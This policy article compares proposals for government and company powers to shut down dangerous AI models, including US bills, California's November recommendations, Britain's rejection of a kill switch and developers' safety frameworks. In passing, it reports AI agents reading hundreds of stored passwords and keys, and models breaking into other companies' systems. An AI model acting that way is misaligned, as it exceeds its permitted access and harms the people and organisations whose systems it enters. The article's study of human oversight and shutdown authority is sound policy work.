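Three broader proposals, none of which is law, would place a new AI regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They are the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which the policy publication Transformer compared in "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026). Under the MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. That could keep a dangerous model from reaching users, but some faults appear only after release, and an approval rule doesn't by itself provide a way to halt a model that thousands of businesses already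 use.

### California's recommendations

In 2024, California's legislature passed S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut down a model's training, the model itself and every modified version under their control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes an order he signed on 18 September 2026 as reviving parts of it.

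California Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* gave a state agency until 16 November to recommend whether the law should require a kill switch for the most capable models, with independent organisations regularly checking that it works. The order itself didn't require anyone to build one. The agency was to assess whether such a requirement was technically feasible and whether it would help.

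Under the recommendations released on 18 November, companies would have to develop independently verified protocols for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Lost Coast Outpost (2026), a local news site in northern California, adds that the state's power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Developers of large systems would also have to demonstrate that they can shut a model down, which is a better test than a written plan.

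Companies would have 48 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of the current 15 days. The AI Kill Switch Act also allows 15 days, which is far too long if the government needs the report to decide on an emergency stop. OpenAI's agents, for example, read hundreds of stored passwords and keys within hours of the company's third alert.

California would also rely on outside auditors for much of its technical knowledge, and they may not be independent enough. Rif Saurous of the evaluator METR told a state senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the AI companies that engage them. The recommendations suggest that the state consider assigning auditors itself.

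None of this is law yet. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with the legislature on "real shutdown authority", and legislators can introduce bills from 7 December.

### Britain's objection

In September 2026, the British government rejected a proposed last-resort power to shut down dangerous AI. Lloyd (2026), in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*, quotes the Cabinet Office saying that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off". Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) relays the reasoning from a BBC report that blocking a model inside Britain would achieve little if the same model remained available abroad or someone developed another like it.

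The argument works well against a switch meant to remove a dangerous capability from the world. It is weaker when the system doing the damage runs on British servers or has access to a British hospital's records. Cutting the system off in Britain would protect the hospital even if the model kept running in California.

The government has not ruled out changing its position. On 23 September the AI minister, Narayan (2026), told the chair of Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The committee's report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists the lack of a power to stop AI systems among ten gaps in the country's rules.

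On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and said Britain would pursue this through its 2027 G20 presidency. An international agreement would help address models remaining available in other countries. But it may take years, and a principle of human control doesn't determine who in Britain may order a stop.

### What the developers have promised

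The leading developers' safety frameworks mostly concern decisions made before release. Perez compared the versions in force in 2026 and found that none commits the developer to including a way to interrupt its models.

| Framework | What it commits the company to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Delaying development and deployment "as needed", in two of three scenarios about competitors |
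| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Withholding a model from release if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Halting further development of a model at the highest risk level until the company has specified strong enough safeguards |
| Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard | Documenting how to interrupt a system and turn features off, and closing the gap or discontinuing the system if it proves unfit for its purpose |

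Microsoft's standard is the only one of the four that explicitly covers interruption. In it, Microsoft asks developers to state how long it takes to turn off a feature everywhere, which every customer of an AI agent would find useful to know. But Microsoft assumes that a way to interrupt the system already exists.

Developers who sign a voluntary EU code for general-purpose models commit to restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model if they themselves judge its risks to society at large to be unacceptable.

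A company that hasn't committed to stopping a model may still be able and willing to do so. Anthropic took Fable 5 offline within hours of the government's order. In August 2026 OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached its highest risk level for cybersecurity. The company paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security rules and moved the model into isolated test environments, where development continued. This containment mode was probably a better response than deleting the model or carrying on as before. But companies can change their practice at any time, and outsiders can't tell in advance what would lead a company to halt a model that is earning money.

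### Should the company or the government decide?

The company running a system usually knows the most about it, so it can find the sub-agents, read the logs and choose a stop that leaves no payment half finished. But it has an incentive to stop too late, like an employee who is held responsible for a false stop. Officials have the opposite incentive, because the public will blame them for a disaster but they don't bear the losses from an outage.

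The June directive shows what can happen without a law designed for stopping AI systems. The government said it was worried about a weakness in the safeguards, but it used export controls, which exist to keep technology from foreigners and were a poor fit for that problem. It has published neither the directive nor a specific security finding. An executive order on AI that the president had signed a week earlier provided no basis for the directive.

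The government stopped the model without a shutdown law. It also got OpenAI to delay the release of GPT-5.6 that summer, relying only on voluntary agreements, and OpenAI complied under protest. Opponents of such a law might see the episode as proof that governments can't be trusted with the power to stop a model. But without a law, the government can still improvise, with fewer limits on what it may demand, so the decision isn't left to companies.

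Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". California's proposal seems the most sensible division of responsibility so far, because the company must be able to stop its system and the state steps in if the company refuses. It would work only if the state learned of an incident in time and had people who could judge the company's explanation.

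#### Wrongful orders

A government could use a shutdown power to punish a company that has criticised it, or to favour a competitor. The AI Kill Switch Act offers some protection, since the Secretary must identify an incident, keep the response proportionate to it and explain the decision to Congress. But the official who issued the order also decides the first appeal, so a company may have to wait for a court to rule, which might not happen until its customers have moved to another supplier.

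A good safeguard would be for each order to expire automatically after perhaps a few days unless a judge agreed to extend it. The government could still act at once, but it would soon have to show its evidence to someone independent. This would be better than suspending every order until a court had ruled, which would make the power useless against an agent that is breaking into computers now. The courts would need technical advisers to review these orders, preferably ones whom neither side pays.

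#### Services that depend on the model

A justified order can also do harm if hospitals or utilities rely on the model. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) raised the question of business continuity soon after Lieu and Moran introduced their bill. S.B. 1047 would have required developers to consider the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

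The AI Kill Switch Act only partly addresses this. The Secretary must consider disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the general rules, but emergency orders need only be proportionate to the incident. A proportionate order could still cut off a hospital that has no fallback. Lawmakers could fix this by applying the same duty to emergency orders and requiring essential services to keep a tested fallback.

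#### Models that anyone can download

A developer ordered to shut down an open-weight model can't stop the copies people have already downloaded. The AI Kill Switch Act has the Secretary consider how developers release their weights when updating which systems the Act covers, but covering a model doesn't give its developer control over copies on other people's computers.

Lieu answers that the urgent danger comes from advanced closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026) quotes him as saying that such models are already breaking into other companies. A switch at the developer would work on these models. But the best downloadable models are only months behind, so the same abilities may soon be available in models that no developer can switch off.

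Someone other than the developer would have to stop a downloaded copy where it runs. Perez found no law in force that provides for stopping an agent through its servers, chips or power supply, and proposes a public emergency power over that infrastructure. Such a power could halt a known copy in a commercial data centre but not a copy that nobody has found, so the last reliable chance to withhold a dangerous model is before its developer publishes the weights. The British committee lists the power to stop and safeguards for irreversible release as separate gaps.
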